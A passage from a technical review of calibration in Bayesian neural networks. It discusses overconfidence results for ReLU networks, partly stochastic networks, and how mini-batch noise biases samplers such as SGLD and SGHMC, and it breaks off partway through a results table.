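Hein and colleagues showed that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 as an input moves away from the training data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, studied the case where the weights have a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. They treated the network's score as a linear function of the weights near $\mu$, so that the score also has a normal distribution, and then applied MacKay's approximation.

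When an input is multiplied by a growing factor $\delta$, both the mean and the standard deviation of the score grow in proportion to $\delta$ past the last bend of the network. The standard deviation grows because small changes in the slope change the score more at larger distances. Since both grow at the same rate, the confidence approaches a limit below 1. For example, if the mean is $m = 4\delta$ and the variance is $v = 25\delta^2$, the confidence is 0.77 at $\delta = 1$ and approaches 0.78 as $\delta$ grows, whereas the confidence of the single network with the mean weights approaches 1.

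The same holds if only the weights of the last layer are random. For that case the bound is

$$\lim_{\delta\to\infty} \text{confidence} \;\le\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\pi/8}\,\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right),$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance in the direction in which the weights vary least. This is the sense in which the title recommends being Bayesian "just a bit".

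The guarantee is narrower than the title suggests. It covers two-class ReLU networks with a normal distribution over the weights, and it relies on two approximations for the averaged prediction. The normal distribution does not have to approximate the posterior, so the theorem applies to normally distributed weights in general. The limiting confidence is below 1 but need not be near 0.5. If $\|\mu\| = 10$ and $\lambda_{\min} = 0.01$, the bound on it differs from 1 by less than $10^{-60}$. The theorem also does not address whether predictions on ordinary test inputs are calibrated.

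The experiments used Laplace approximations, which centre a normal distribution on the trained weights and set its spread from the curvature of the loss there. The next table gives the average confidence, in per cent, on images of random noise with all pixel values multiplied by 2,000. An ideal classifier would be 1% confident on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 10% confident on the other datasets.

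| Training data | Trained network | Temperature scaling | Laplace, last layer | Laplace, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 55.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 17.4 | 61.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.7 | 98.4 | 27.5 | 62.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 5.9 | 37.1 |

The last-layer method was close to ideal on the three colour datasets but failed completely on MNIST. The test is also lenient, because Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width of the prior partly by rewarding low confidence on random noise, and the test used the same kind of input, scaled up.

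The last-layer method also reduced confidence near the training data. On the task of distinguishing two easily confused MNIST digits, it lowered average confidence on ordinary test digits from 99.9% to 79.4%. Networks usually classify MNIST digits almost without error, so these predictions were probably severely underconfident.

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, addresses the far-away limit. A finite ReLU network has finitely many bends, so the variance of its score grows only with the square of the distance. The researchers added a random function built from infinitely many ReLU units, whose variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance. The mean score still grows linearly, so the shrunken score tends to zero. In the example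 above, adding $\delta^3$ to the variance gives a confidence of 0.64 at $\delta = 100$ and 0.52 at $\delta = 10{,}000$. They proved, again using a linearised network, that in this limit the confidence becomes equal across all classes, however many there are. The correction can be applied to an already trained network without changing its mean scores.

### Networks that make the same mistakes

Averaging reduces confidence only where the sampled networks differ. If the score has mean 4 and variance 0.1 across the sampled networks, the averaged probability is 0.98, whether or not the prediction is right. Suppose every photograph of a boat in a training set also includes water. The sampled networks may all treat water as evidence of a boat and confidently predict one in a photograph of an empty lake. Under a correct model and an exact posterior, such shared errors occur only as often as the predicted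 probabilities imply. If the model is wrong or the samples cover only part of the posterior, they can be much more frequent.

*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that samples can cover the posterior incompletely even when producing them takes a great deal of computation. The researchers re-examined three long runs, or chains, of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that Izmailov and colleagues had produced for CIFAR-10 with 512 specialised processors. All three chains predicted the same class for 90% of ordinary test images, but for fewer than 60% of images with certain kinds of corruption. To check whether the chains disagreed only because each had a limited number of samples, the researchers built artificial chains by resampling the first one. These agreed on more than 94% of images in every test set. So samples within one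 chain agree on some predictions that differ in other chains, and an average over one chain understates the disagreement in the full posterior.

### A prior that favours very confident functions

The guarantee requires the true function to be a typical draw from the prior. Sharma and colleagues point out that practitioners usually choose vague priors over weights for convenience rather than to express beliefs about how the data arose. A prior that looks vague over the weights can imply a quite specific distribution over predictions.

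Exact averaging can still give overconfident predictions if the prior is too wide. Suppose a model has one weight, which is also the score of class 1 for every input. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, only 0.3% of its draws have a confidence above 0.95. With standard deviation 10, 77% do. If five training labels are all class 1, the posterior predictive probability that a sixth is also class 1 is 0.75 under the narrow prior and 0.98 under the wide one. If the true score comes from the narrow prior, the sixth label is class 1 in 75% of such cases, so the wide prior's prediction is overconfident by 23 percentage points.

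This seems to contradict another result of Kristiadi and colleagues, who proved that confidence falls as the prior gets wider. In their setting, however, the normal distribution stays centred on the trained weights, so a wider prior only adds spread. In an exact posterior, a wider prior also makes larger weights plausible, and these produce more extreme scores. Which effect is stronger depends on the data and the network.

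### A wrong likelihood

Suppose a regression model assumes that measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is really 2. After 100 examples, the posterior for the mean is narrow and roughly in the right place, but the 95% intervals for new measurements contain only about 38% of them. More data doesn't help, because the model's noise level is fixed at the wrong value.

A similar error occurs in classification, where the likelihood multiplies the probabilities of the training labels as if each label were separate evidence. If a dataset contains every image twice, the likelihood counts the same evidence twice, and the posterior is too narrow.

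Averaging can also fail when the model's set of functions is too restrictive. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) describes how such models can become "confidently wrong", as the posterior concentrates on predictions away from the truth. Neural networks are flexible enough to avoid much of this problem, but many different networks then fit the training data perfectly, and the prior has more influence over which of them dominate the average. The paper's results suggest that even the full Bayesian predictive distribution may be poorly calibrated.

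### Randomness in only some of the weights

Many methods save compute by giving a distribution to some of the weights and fixing the rest at their trained values. The most common choice is to make only the last layer random. The averaged networks then combine the same internal features in different ways. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) names these fixed features as a limitation of last-layer methods.

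In regression, a model with random weights only in the last layer is also limited in the shape of its predictions. Its output is a linear function of those weights, so normally distributed weights always give a normally distributed output. If the true answer is either about −1 or about 1, such a model cannot represent the two peaks. Sharma and colleagues proved that a few random weights are enough if they are earlier in the network. Any conditional distribution can be written as a fixed function of the input and some independent noise, and a network that receives noise early can represent that function. For an output with $n$ numbers, $n$ random offsets suffice, given a wide enough network and a continuous target, though training may not find the right distribution. The limit on shape doesn't apply to classifiers, because even a network with no random weights can output any set of class probabilities.

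Linhard and Filippone (2026), in *Sparsifying Stochasticity, Not Capacity*, tested the theorem on a target with two peaks. They measured how far, on average, probability would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. This distance was 0.074 for a network with one random offset in its first layer. Randomising a single last-layer parameter gave 0.568, and randomising all the last-layer parameters gave 0.495, not far below the 0.681 of a model that predicts only the median. On eight standard tabular datasets, where the likelihoods had simpler shapes, a network with about half its weights fixed performed as well as one with all its weights random, even when the fixed weights were chosen at random.

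Full randomness is not always better in practice either. Sharma and colleagues compared partly and fully random networks on eight datasets with four approximate methods, and found no systematic benefit from making all the weights random. On tabular regression with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, sampling more of the weights helped at first and then made little difference. In one image experiment they used variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior by optimisation, and measured NLL:

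| Random weights | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 NLL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.187 | 0.862 |
| All | 0.214 | 0.944 |
| Output layer | 0.189 | 0.933 |
| Output layer and last block | 0.168 | 0.834 |

Randomising only the output layer was worse than using no randomness on CIFAR-100, but randomising the last block of layers gave the best result on both datasets. The last-block version was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network (79.00% against 79.33% on CIFAR-100), so its better NLL probably reflects better probabilities, though the experiment did not measure ECE directly. Rochussen (2024), in *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks*, offers a partial explanation for such successes. Swapping two hidden units leaves a network's function unchanged, so the full posterior contains many equivalent copies of each solution, which simple approximations handle badly. Fixing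 some weights can remove these copies.

Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether it is enough to make only the last layer Bayesian. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, argue that last-layer methods underestimate epistemic uncertainty. Their method includes an estimate of the earlier layers' contribution in the last-layer variance calculation, which provably never lowers the variance. On CIFAR-10, ECE fell from 0.046 to 0.029, though each figure has a standard error of about 0.01. NLL improved on all five tabular datasets. Dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time, had an ECE of 0.013 when applied throughout the network and 0.031 when applied only to the last layer.

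Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) compared last-layer and full-network versions of a linearised model in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* and found no practical difference. On nine tabular datasets, the last-layer version never had a higher ECE than the full-network version, and the two differed by at most 0.004. When a small language model judged film reviews, the variance of the predictions separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in both versions (0.823 against 0.842, where 0.5 is chance), and the last-layer version was ten times faster. They conclude that epistemic uncertainty comes mainly from how a network uses its features, not from the features themselves.

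Whether randomness in the last layer alone is enough may depend on the difficulty of the task. *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025) reports that last-layer and fully random versions of an 18-layer network were about equally good at recognising unfamiliar images after training on CIFAR-10, but that the fully random version was better on CINIC-10, a harder dataset. The prior also matters, because a wider prior on the last layer increases that layer's variance and could hide the missing contribution of the earlier layers. Both 2026 papers approximate the earlier layers linearly around one trained network, so neither measures how much disagreement would come from sampling networks with substantially different features.

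## How do samplers work, and what does mini-batch noise do to them?

Samplers produce the networks for a Bayesian average one at a time. They start from some setting of the weights and repeatedly make random changes, so that over a long run they visit each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. With the full dataset, a simple test can remove the systematic error. Samplers that use mini-batches usually skip the test, and their gradient noise tends to make the sampled distribution wider than the posterior.

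All the samplers below use the function

$$U(w) = -\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) - \log p(w),$$

which physicists would call a potential energy. The posterior is proportional to $\exp(-U(w))$, so low energy means high probability. Apart from a constant factor, $U$ is the ordinary training loss with weight decay, and standard training software can compute its gradient.

### The Metropolis-Hastings test

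A Metropolis-Hastings sampler at $w$ draws a proposal $w'$ from a distribution $q(w' \mid w)$ and accepts it with probability

$$A = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\exp(-U(w'))\, q(w \mid w')}{\exp(-U(w))\, q(w' \mid w)}\right).$$

If it rejects the proposal, it stays at $w$ and counts $w$ again. The intractable constant $p(\mathcal{D})$ cancels in the ratio.

Suppose setting A has three times the posterior density of setting B, and the sampler is as likely to propose B when it is at A as it is to propose A when it is at B. It always accepts a move from B to A, but accepts only a third of the moves from A to B. If it is at A three times as often as at B, equally many moves go each way, so the 3 to 1 ratio stays the same. The same balance holds for every pair of settings, so once the chain's samples follow the posterior, later samples do too.

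For neural networks, the acceptance test takes a lot of compute because $U$ sums a term for every training example. A random change to millions of weights also almost always makes the fit worse, so the sampler rejects nearly every proposal unless the changes are tiny.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the gradient to find distant proposals that the test will still accept. It treats the weights as the position of a moving particle with momentum $r$ and total energy $H(w, r) = U(w) + \frac{1}{2}\|r\|^2$. Each iteration draws a new momentum from a standard normal distribution and simulates the motion with a number of "leapfrog" steps of size $\delta$:

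$$r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\delta}{2}\nabla U(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \delta r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\delta}{2}\nabla U(w).$$

The sampler then accepts the end point with probability $\min(1, \exp(H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}))$. Exact motion would conserve $H$, and the sampler would accept every proposal, so the test only corrects the errors of the simulation. For $U = w^2/2$, a particle that starts at $w = 1$ with $r = 0.5$ moves in one step of size 0.1 to $w = 1.045$ with $r = 0.398$. Its energy rises from 0.62500 to 0.62512, so the acceptance probability is 0.9999.

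Each leapfrog step in HMC needs a gradient over the full dataset, so Izmailov and colleagues needed 512 specialised processors to run it on CIFAR-10.

### Langevin dynamics and SGLD

With a single leapfrog step per iteration, HMC becomes Langevin dynamics. Writing $\epsilon$ for $\delta^2/2$, the proposal is

$$w' = w - \epsilon \nabla U(w) + \sqrt{2\epsilon}\,\xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

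The gradient pulls the weights towards a better fit, and the injected noise $\xi$ stops them from settling at the best one. The Metropolis-Hastings test can correct the error from finite steps, and it rejects fewer proposals as the steps get smaller.

Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, replaced the full gradient with an estimate from a mini-batch $B$ of $n$ out of $N$ examples, and dropped the test. The update of stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is

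$$w' = w - \epsilon\, \hat g(w) + \sqrt{2\epsilon}\,\xi, \qquad \hat g(w) = -\nabla \log p(w) - \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i \in B} \nabla \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

Their own step size is twice the $\epsilon$ used here. Without the injected noise, the update would be ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

The justification for skipping the test is that both errors vanish as the steps shrink. If the estimate $\hat g$ has noise variance $s^2$, it adds $\epsilon^2 s^2$ to the variance of each step, while the injected noise adds $2\epsilon$. The ratio of the two is $\epsilon s^2/2$, which goes to zero with $\epsilon$. Welling and Teh therefore shrink the step sizes during the run, slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so the chain can still reach any region, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. They tried this on a model with two parameters, 100 data points and a posterior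 with two peaks. Using one example per step and cutting the step size a hundredfold over 10,000 passes through the data, they recovered the posterior very accurately.

Smaller steps also make the chain explore more slowly. Welling and Teh estimated that once the injected noise dominates, the chain needs on the order of $N/n$ steps to cross the posterior, or about one pass through the dataset. According to *(Non-) asymptotic properties of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2015), the error of an average over $K$ steps with shrinking step sizes falls at best as $K^{-1/3}$. Halving the error then takes eight times as many steps, compared with four times as many for an ordinary Monte Carlo average, whose error falls as $K^{-1/2}$. In practice, researchers often stop shrinking the step size, which leaves a permanent bias.

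### How wide the samples become

A posterior with one weight shows the size of this bias. Let the posterior be normal with mean 0 and precision $h$, where precision is the reciprocal of the variance, so the correct variance is $1/h$ and the gradient is $\nabla U = hw$. Let the mini-batch noise $\zeta$ have mean 0 and the same variance $s^2$ everywhere. One SGLD update is then

$$w' = (1 - \epsilon h)\,w - \epsilon \zeta + \sqrt{2\epsilon}\,\xi.$$

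The three terms are independent, so their variances add. Once the chain has settled, the variance $v$ is the same before and after the update:

$$v = (1-\epsilon h)^2 v + \epsilon^2 s^2 + 2\epsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v = \frac{2 + \epsilon s^2}{h\,(2 - \epsilon h)}.$$

*Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (Paulin and Whalley, 2026) gives the same expression for $h = 1$. In that case, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $s^2 = 20$, the variance is $4/1.9 \approx 2.1$ instead of 1. The finite step accounts for 0.05 of the excess and the mini-batch noise for the rest.

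| Step size $\epsilon$ | Variance, full-data gradients | Variance, mini-batches ($s^2 = 20$) | Steps until the starting point's influence halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 2.11 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 69 |
| 0.001 | 1.0005 | 1.01 | 693 |

Larger batches also reduce the variance. With four times as many examples per batch, $s^2$ drops to 5, and the variance at a step size of 0.1 falls to 1.32.

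Both errors widen the distribution and so make the averaged predictions less confident. Suppose the weight is the score of a class, shifted so that its posterior mean is 2. By MacKay's approximation, the exact posterior gives the class a probability of 0.845, while SGLD with a variance of 2.1 gives 0.815. If such predictions are right 80% of the time, the inaccurate sampler is better calibrated than the exact posterior, because its error offsets the posterior's overconfidence. But if they are right 84.5% of the time, the sampler is underconfident. So a lower calibration error is not evidence that a sampler has reached the posterior.

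The extra width differs by direction, so it does not act like a single posterior temperature. In the example, the variance is 2.1 times too large in a direction of precision 1. With the same step size and noise, it is 4 times too large in a direction of precision 10, and the chain diverges at a precision of 20 or more. Networks have directions of very different precision, so the noise distorts the shape of the distribution as well as its size. A chain may also miss whole regions of the posterior, which makes the average too confident and can partly cancel the effect of the extra width.

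The variance formula holds for any noise distribution with variance $s^2$, but other properties of the sampled distribution depend on more than the noise's variance. Paulin and Whalley considered noise that is usually zero and occasionally very large. When the fourth moment of the noise, which measures how extreme the spikes are, stays fixed and finite, the distance between the sampled distribution and the posterior shrinks in proportion to the step size $\epsilon$. If only the variance is fixed, the worst-case distance shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so halving the step size removes 29% of the error instead of half. Their theory assumes a posterior with one peak, which neural networks don't have.

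### Why more data can make SGLD worse

Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018), in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, studied how SGLD behaves as the dataset size $N$ grows. Practitioners usually set the step size in proportion to $1/N$, because the gradient of $U$ grows with $N$. But when a mini-batch gradient is scaled up to the full dataset, its variance grows with $N^2$.

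Suppose each example contributes 1 to the precision and has a gradient variance of 1, the batch has 10 examples, and $\epsilon = 0.1/N$. The formula then gives:

| Examples $N$ | Posterior variance | SGLD variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0054 | 54 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0053 | 527 |

The posterior narrows as the data accumulate, but the spread of the SGLD samples does not shrink with it. In the last row, removing the injected noise changes the variance by only 0.2%, so SGLD is practically the same as SGD. Brosse and colleagues proved that, for Bayesian linear regression with one weight, the distance between the SGLD distribution and the posterior does not vanish. For a broader class of single-peaked posteriors, they proved that SGLD and SGD become alike as $N$ grows. In a test with up to 100,000 simulated examples, the average of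 the samples stayed at a roughly constant distance from the best fit for both methods, while for full-data Langevin dynamics the distance fell as $1/N$.

They recommend control variates, which reduce the gradient noise itself. The sampler first finds the best-fitting weights $w^*$ and then uses the difference between each example's gradient at $w$ and at $w^*$. Near $w^*$ the two gradients nearly cancel, so the noise variance grows only with $N$. After the initial search for $w^*$, the method reaches an accuracy of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ with a number of gradient computations that does not grow with $N$. However, this relies on the samples staying near $w^*$, and a neural network posterior has many separate regions of good fit. One can instead shrink the steps faster than $1/N$ or use larger batches, but the amount of computation then grows in proportion to $N$.

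### Momentum and mini-batches

HMC travels much further per iteration than Langevin dynamics, but simply running it with mini-batch gradients fails because the gradient noise randomly changes the momentum. Each leapfrog step adds $\delta^2 s^2/2$ to the energy of each weight on average, and nothing removes this added energy.

Chen, Fox and Guestrin addressed this in 2014 with stochastic-gradient HMC, which adds friction $c$ to drain the extra energy:

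$$r \leftarrow (1 - \delta c)\,r - \delta\,\hat g(w) + \sqrt{2\delta\,(c - \hat b)}\;\xi, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \delta r.$$

Here $\hat b$ is an estimate of $\delta s^2/2$, the part of the required noise that the mini-batch already supplies. Balancing the energy gained and lost, and ignoring terms in $\delta^2c^2$, gives each component of the momentum a variance of

$$1 + \frac{\delta s^2/2 - \hat b}{c}$$

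instead of the correct value of 1. With a perfect estimate the error disappears. With $\hat b = 0$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $s^2 = 20$, the variance is 1.10 at $c = 1$ and 1.01 at $c = 10$. Strong friction hides the noise but also stops the particle from coasting, which was the point of using momentum. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, observe that practitioners typically run such samplers with heavy friction, probably at the cost of efficiency.

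Betancourt (2015), in *The Fundamental Incompatibility of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Data Subsampling*, argued that the conflict between HMC and subsampling is unavoidable in general. HMC is efficient because its long trajectories stay on a surface of constant energy, but a trajectory computed with gradients from a subset of the data follows the surface of a different posterior. Betancourt examined several ways of subsampling and concluded that all of them compromise HMC's exploration of the full posterior. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Energy Conserving Subsampling* (2017) responded with two versions of HMC that use the same subset for a whole trajectory and its acceptance test, which keeps the energy consistent within each iteration.

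Restoring the Metropolis-Hastings test does not fix mini-batch HMC for large networks either. The test compares total energies, so small errors in each weight add up. An average energy rise of 0.0001 per weight adds up to 100 in a network with a million weights, which gives an acceptance probability of $\exp(-100)$, or less than $10^{-43}$. Zambon, Caruso and colleagues (2026) tried HMC with mini-batch gradients and a test on the full data in *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches*, but had to make the trajectories very short to keep the acceptance probability from becoming negligible. Sommer and colleagues cite similarly extreme rejection rates from Garriga-Alonso and Fortuin (2021) when they explain why their own sampler omits the test. The penalty method keeps the test but lowers the acceptance probability to compensate for noise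 in the energy estimate.

### Cyclical step sizes

A fixed step size forces a compromise, because large steps distort the distribution and small ones leave the chain stuck in one region. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proposed a schedule that repeatedly lowers the step size along a cosine curve and then resets it. For cycles of $C$ steps, the step size at step $k$ is

$$\epsilon_k = \frac{\epsilon_0}{2}\left[\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi\,((k-1) \bmod C)}{C}\right) + 1\right].$$

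*Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang, 2025) describes the schedule as alternating between finding new regions and refining locally. The sampler keeps networks only from the later part of each cycle, when the bias is small. In the example with one weight, the equilibrium variance is 2.1 at a step size of 0.1 and 1.11 at 0.01.

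The schedule doesn't make the samples exact. If each cycle ends in a different region, each region supplies about the same number of networks, even if one has far more posterior probability than another. The method therefore resembles a deep ensemble with some local sampling around each member.

### Subtracting the mini-batch noise

If the variance of the mini-batch noise is known, the sampler can inject correspondingly less noise of its own. In the running example, each update needs a total noise variance of $2\epsilon = 0.2$, and the mini-batch supplies $\epsilon^2 s^2 = 0.01 \times 20 = 0.2$. The sampler should therefore inject none, and the variance of the samples falls from 2.1 to 1.05. With $s^2 = 40$, the mini-batch would supply 0.4, which is more than the total needed, so this correction only works when the mini-batch noise is small enough.

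Zambon and colleagues' pseudo-Langevin sampler applies this idea to Langevin dynamics with momentum and friction. It estimates the gradient variance of each weight from repeated mini-batches, then reduces the injected noise by the amount the mini-batches already contribute. It also gives each weight a fictitious mass. A heavier weight reacts less to each gradient, so the sampler can choose masses that keep the mini-batch noise to a small share of the total, such as 3%. The choice of masses doesn't change the target distribution of the weights, and keeping the mini-batch noise small makes it safe to ignore correlations between the noise in different weights. The sampler periodically remeasures the variances and adjusts the masses.

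They tested the sampler on networks with three layers and 11,160, 101,610 and 1,006,110 weights. The task was to sort vectors of 100 plus and minus ones into ten classes, with 35.5% of the entries flipped at random. On the smallest network, the sampler's average loss, training error and size of the weights were within about 2% of those from full-data HMC. HMC was faster on the two smaller networks, but on the largest it could barely move from its starting point, while the pseudo-Langevin sampler reached its equilibrium spread. So nobody has checked the sampler's accuracy against HMC at a million weights.

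The researchers also varied the temperature. They divide the training loss by the number of examples, so the Bayes posterior, which is at $T = 1$ in this report's notation, is at about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ in theirs for the largest network. At about half that temperature, the sampled networks misclassified 1.4% of the training examples and 17% of the test examples. At about 1.5 times that temperature, the test error was near its minimum of 11.3%, close to the roughly 10% that is almost unavoidable on this task. Warm sampling therefore gave a lower test error than cold sampling, the reverse of what Wenzel and colleagues found. However, these are error rates of individual networks, and the researchers did not measure the calibration of averaged predictions.

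### Sampling with mini-batch noise alone

Sommer and colleagues asked whether mini-batches could supply all the noise a sampler needs. They started from microcanonical Langevin dynamics, in which the particle moves at constant speed and the gradient and noise change only its direction. Earlier work had shown that such noise leaves the posterior unchanged at any strength, provided it is equally strong in every direction. A sampler would not need to measure or subtract mini-batch noise that met this condition.

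Mini-batch noise is usually uneven, because some weights have much noisier gradients than others. Sommer and colleagues proved that, in the limit of small steps, uneven noise shifts the stationary distribution away from the posterior. They reduce the shift by preconditioning, here rescaling each weight by a running estimate of its gradient noise so that the noise has about the same strength for every weight. The estimate ignores correlations between weights.

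They compared the samplers on three test distributions with ten variables: a normal distribution that is much wider in some directions than in others, a set of banana-shaped ridges (Rosenbrock) and a funnel that narrows sharply. They added four kinds of artificial noise to the gradients and tuned each sampler's step size separately. The bias in the next table is the squared error in the estimated mean of each variable's square, divided by the variance of that square. "Plain" and "preconditioned" are the two versions of the new sampler, and SGHMC is stochastic-gradient HMC.

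| Target | Noise | Plain | Preconditioned | SGLD | SGHMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Equal in all directions | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.033 | 0.095 |
| Normal | Different per variable | 0.245 | 0.038 | 0.184 | 0.186 |
| Normal | Different and correlated | 0.502 | 0.055 | 0.189 | 0.235 |
| Normal | Varying with position | 0.157 | 0.093 | 0.328 | 0.331 |
| Rosenbrock | Equal in all directions | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
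| Rosenbrock | Different per variable | 0.302 | 0.046 | 0.085 | 0.160 |
| Rosenbrock | Different and correlated | 0.265 | 0.070 | 0.074 | 0.085 |
| Rosenbrock | Varying with position | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.079 | 0.095 |
| Funnel | Equal in all directions | 0.014 | 0.021 | 0.141 | 0.128 |
| Funnel | Different per variable | 0.283 | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.077 |
| Funnel | Different and correlated | 0.453 | 0.004 | 0.147 | 0.138 |
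| Funnel | Varying with position | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.241 | 0.218 |

The version without preconditioning is excellent with even noise but often worse than SGLD with uneven noise. Preconditioning lowers the bias in eight of the nine uneven cases, and the preconditioned version beats both older samplers in all nine, though only narrowly for correlated noise on the Rosenbrock target. Preconditioning does not remove the bias, which is still 0.038 on the normal target with different noise per variable, compared with 0.0001 for the same dynamics with noise-free gradients.

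The next experiment used small regression networks with about 700 weights, ten chains per method and batches of 256. The score is the average log predictive density on test data (the negative of NLL), so higher is better. The epoch-wise runs made as many passes through the data as the full-batch sampler, while the batch-wise runs took only as many steps.

| Method | Airfoil | Bike sharing | Energy |
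|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch microcanonical sampler | 0.665 | 0.226 | 2.204 |
| Preconditioned, epoch-wise | 0.633 | 0.221 | 2.018 |
| Plain, epoch-wise | 0.497 | 0.167 | 1.287 |
| SGHMC, epoch-wise | 0.177 | 0.145 | 1.063 |
| Preconditioned, batch-wise | 0.438 | 0.185 | 1.666 |
| SGHMC, batch-wise | −0.176 | −0.092 | 0.062 |

With preconditioning, the new sampler does about as well as the full-batch sampler on the airfoil and bike sharing data, where the differences are within the spread across three data splits. It remains clearly behind on the energy data, although Sommer and colleagues write that preconditioning closes the gap entirely. It matched the full-batch sampler only by processing the same amount of data, so mini-batches saved no passes through the data in this test. Mini-batches do reduce the memory and computation needed for each step, which matters more when the full dataset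 doesn't fit on the hardware.

### Scaling up to image classifiers

With a fixed step size, both versions of the new sampler broke down on a convolutional network with 428,000 weights. The fix uses the energy, which exact microcanonical motion would conserve. The sampler keeps a running estimate of its typical energy error, shortening its steps when errors are unusually large and lengthening them when errors are unusually small. If an error exceeds the estimated 98th percentile, the sampler undoes the step and resets the momentum. Without this safeguard, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%, which is chance level. The rejection rule resembles a Metropolis-Hastings test, but it always rejects steps with errors above the threshold and accepts the rest, so it does not guarantee the correct distribution.

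On CIFAR-10, the researchers used eight chains and an 18-layer network with 11.2 million weights. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, they used four chains and a Vision Transformer with 22 million weights.

| Task | Method | Log predictive density | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | −0.303 | 89.95% | 0.155 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cyclical SGLD | −0.258 | 91.40% | 0.126 |
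| CIFAR-10 | SGHMC | −0.291 | 91.04% | 0.139 |
| CIFAR-10 | Preconditioned and tuned | −0.260 | 91.35% | 0.126 |
| Imagenette | Deep ensemble | −0.986 | 76.88% | 0.337 |
| Imagenette | Cyclical SGLD | −0.782 | 76.38% | 0.333 |
| Imagenette | SGHMC | −0.784 | 75.78% | 0.344 |
| Imagenette | Preconditioned and tuned | −0.771 | 77.32% | 0.311 |

On CIFAR-10, cyclical SGLD and the new sampler differ by no more than the variation between runs. On Imagenette the new sampler is ahead on all three scores, but this lead depends on the step size. Raising the initial value from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered its log predictive density to −1.059, below that of the deep ensemble. The samplers also used roughly twice the compute of the ensemble, because their chains started from trained networks and, on CIFAR-10, sampling took about 10% more compute than training.

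In a language model with 10.8 million weights, the new sampler's advantage over SGHMC was that it tolerated badly chosen step sizes. At its best step size, SGHMC had a lower perplexity (the exponential of NLL) than the new sampler, 4.26 against 4.30. With steps ten times larger, SGHMC's perplexity rose to 10.9 and the new sampler's to only 4.45.

These scores do not measure how close the samples are to the posterior. Sommer and colleagues caution that a high log predictive density does not necessarily mean that a sampler has approximated the posterior faithfully. They also do not report ECE, so their experiments show better probabilities overall but not how much of the improvement comes from calibration rather than accuracy.

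### Adaptive step sizes

Preconditioning rescales each weight separately. Rajpal and colleagues warn that if the scales change during sampling, the samples no longer follow the posterior. In one dimension, if the sampler divides its step size by a factor $G(w)$ that varies with position, the samples follow the posterior multiplied by $G(w)$. A region where $G$ is twice as large gets twice the probability it should have relative to the rest, because the chain moves more slowly there and stays longer. A correction term fixes this, but it takes too much computation for large networks, so most adaptive samplers leave it out. Sommer and colleagues also omit it, treating the scales as locally constant.

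SA-SGLD, the adaptive sampler of Rajpal and colleagues, uses one step size for all the weights. It tracks a running average of the squared length of the gradient, takes shorter steps where gradients are large and longer ones where they are small, and keeps the step between 0.5 and 2 times a base value. Changing the step size amounts to changing the speed of simulated time, so the sampler weights each sample by the length of its step. Otherwise, regions it crosses quickly would be undercounted. Rajpal and colleagues proved that the remaining bias is proportional to the base step size, but they assumed without proof, among other things, that the chain settles into a single distribution.

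The test used MNIST handwritten digits, a fully connected network, batches of 100 and a posterior temperature of 1. One version used a normal prior and the other a horseshoe prior, which favours weights near zero but allows a few large ones. The horseshoe prior creates narrow, steep regions in the posterior, where a fixed step size works poorly.

| Prior | Sampler | NLL | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
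| Normal | SGLD | 0.192 | 95.23% | 5.72% |
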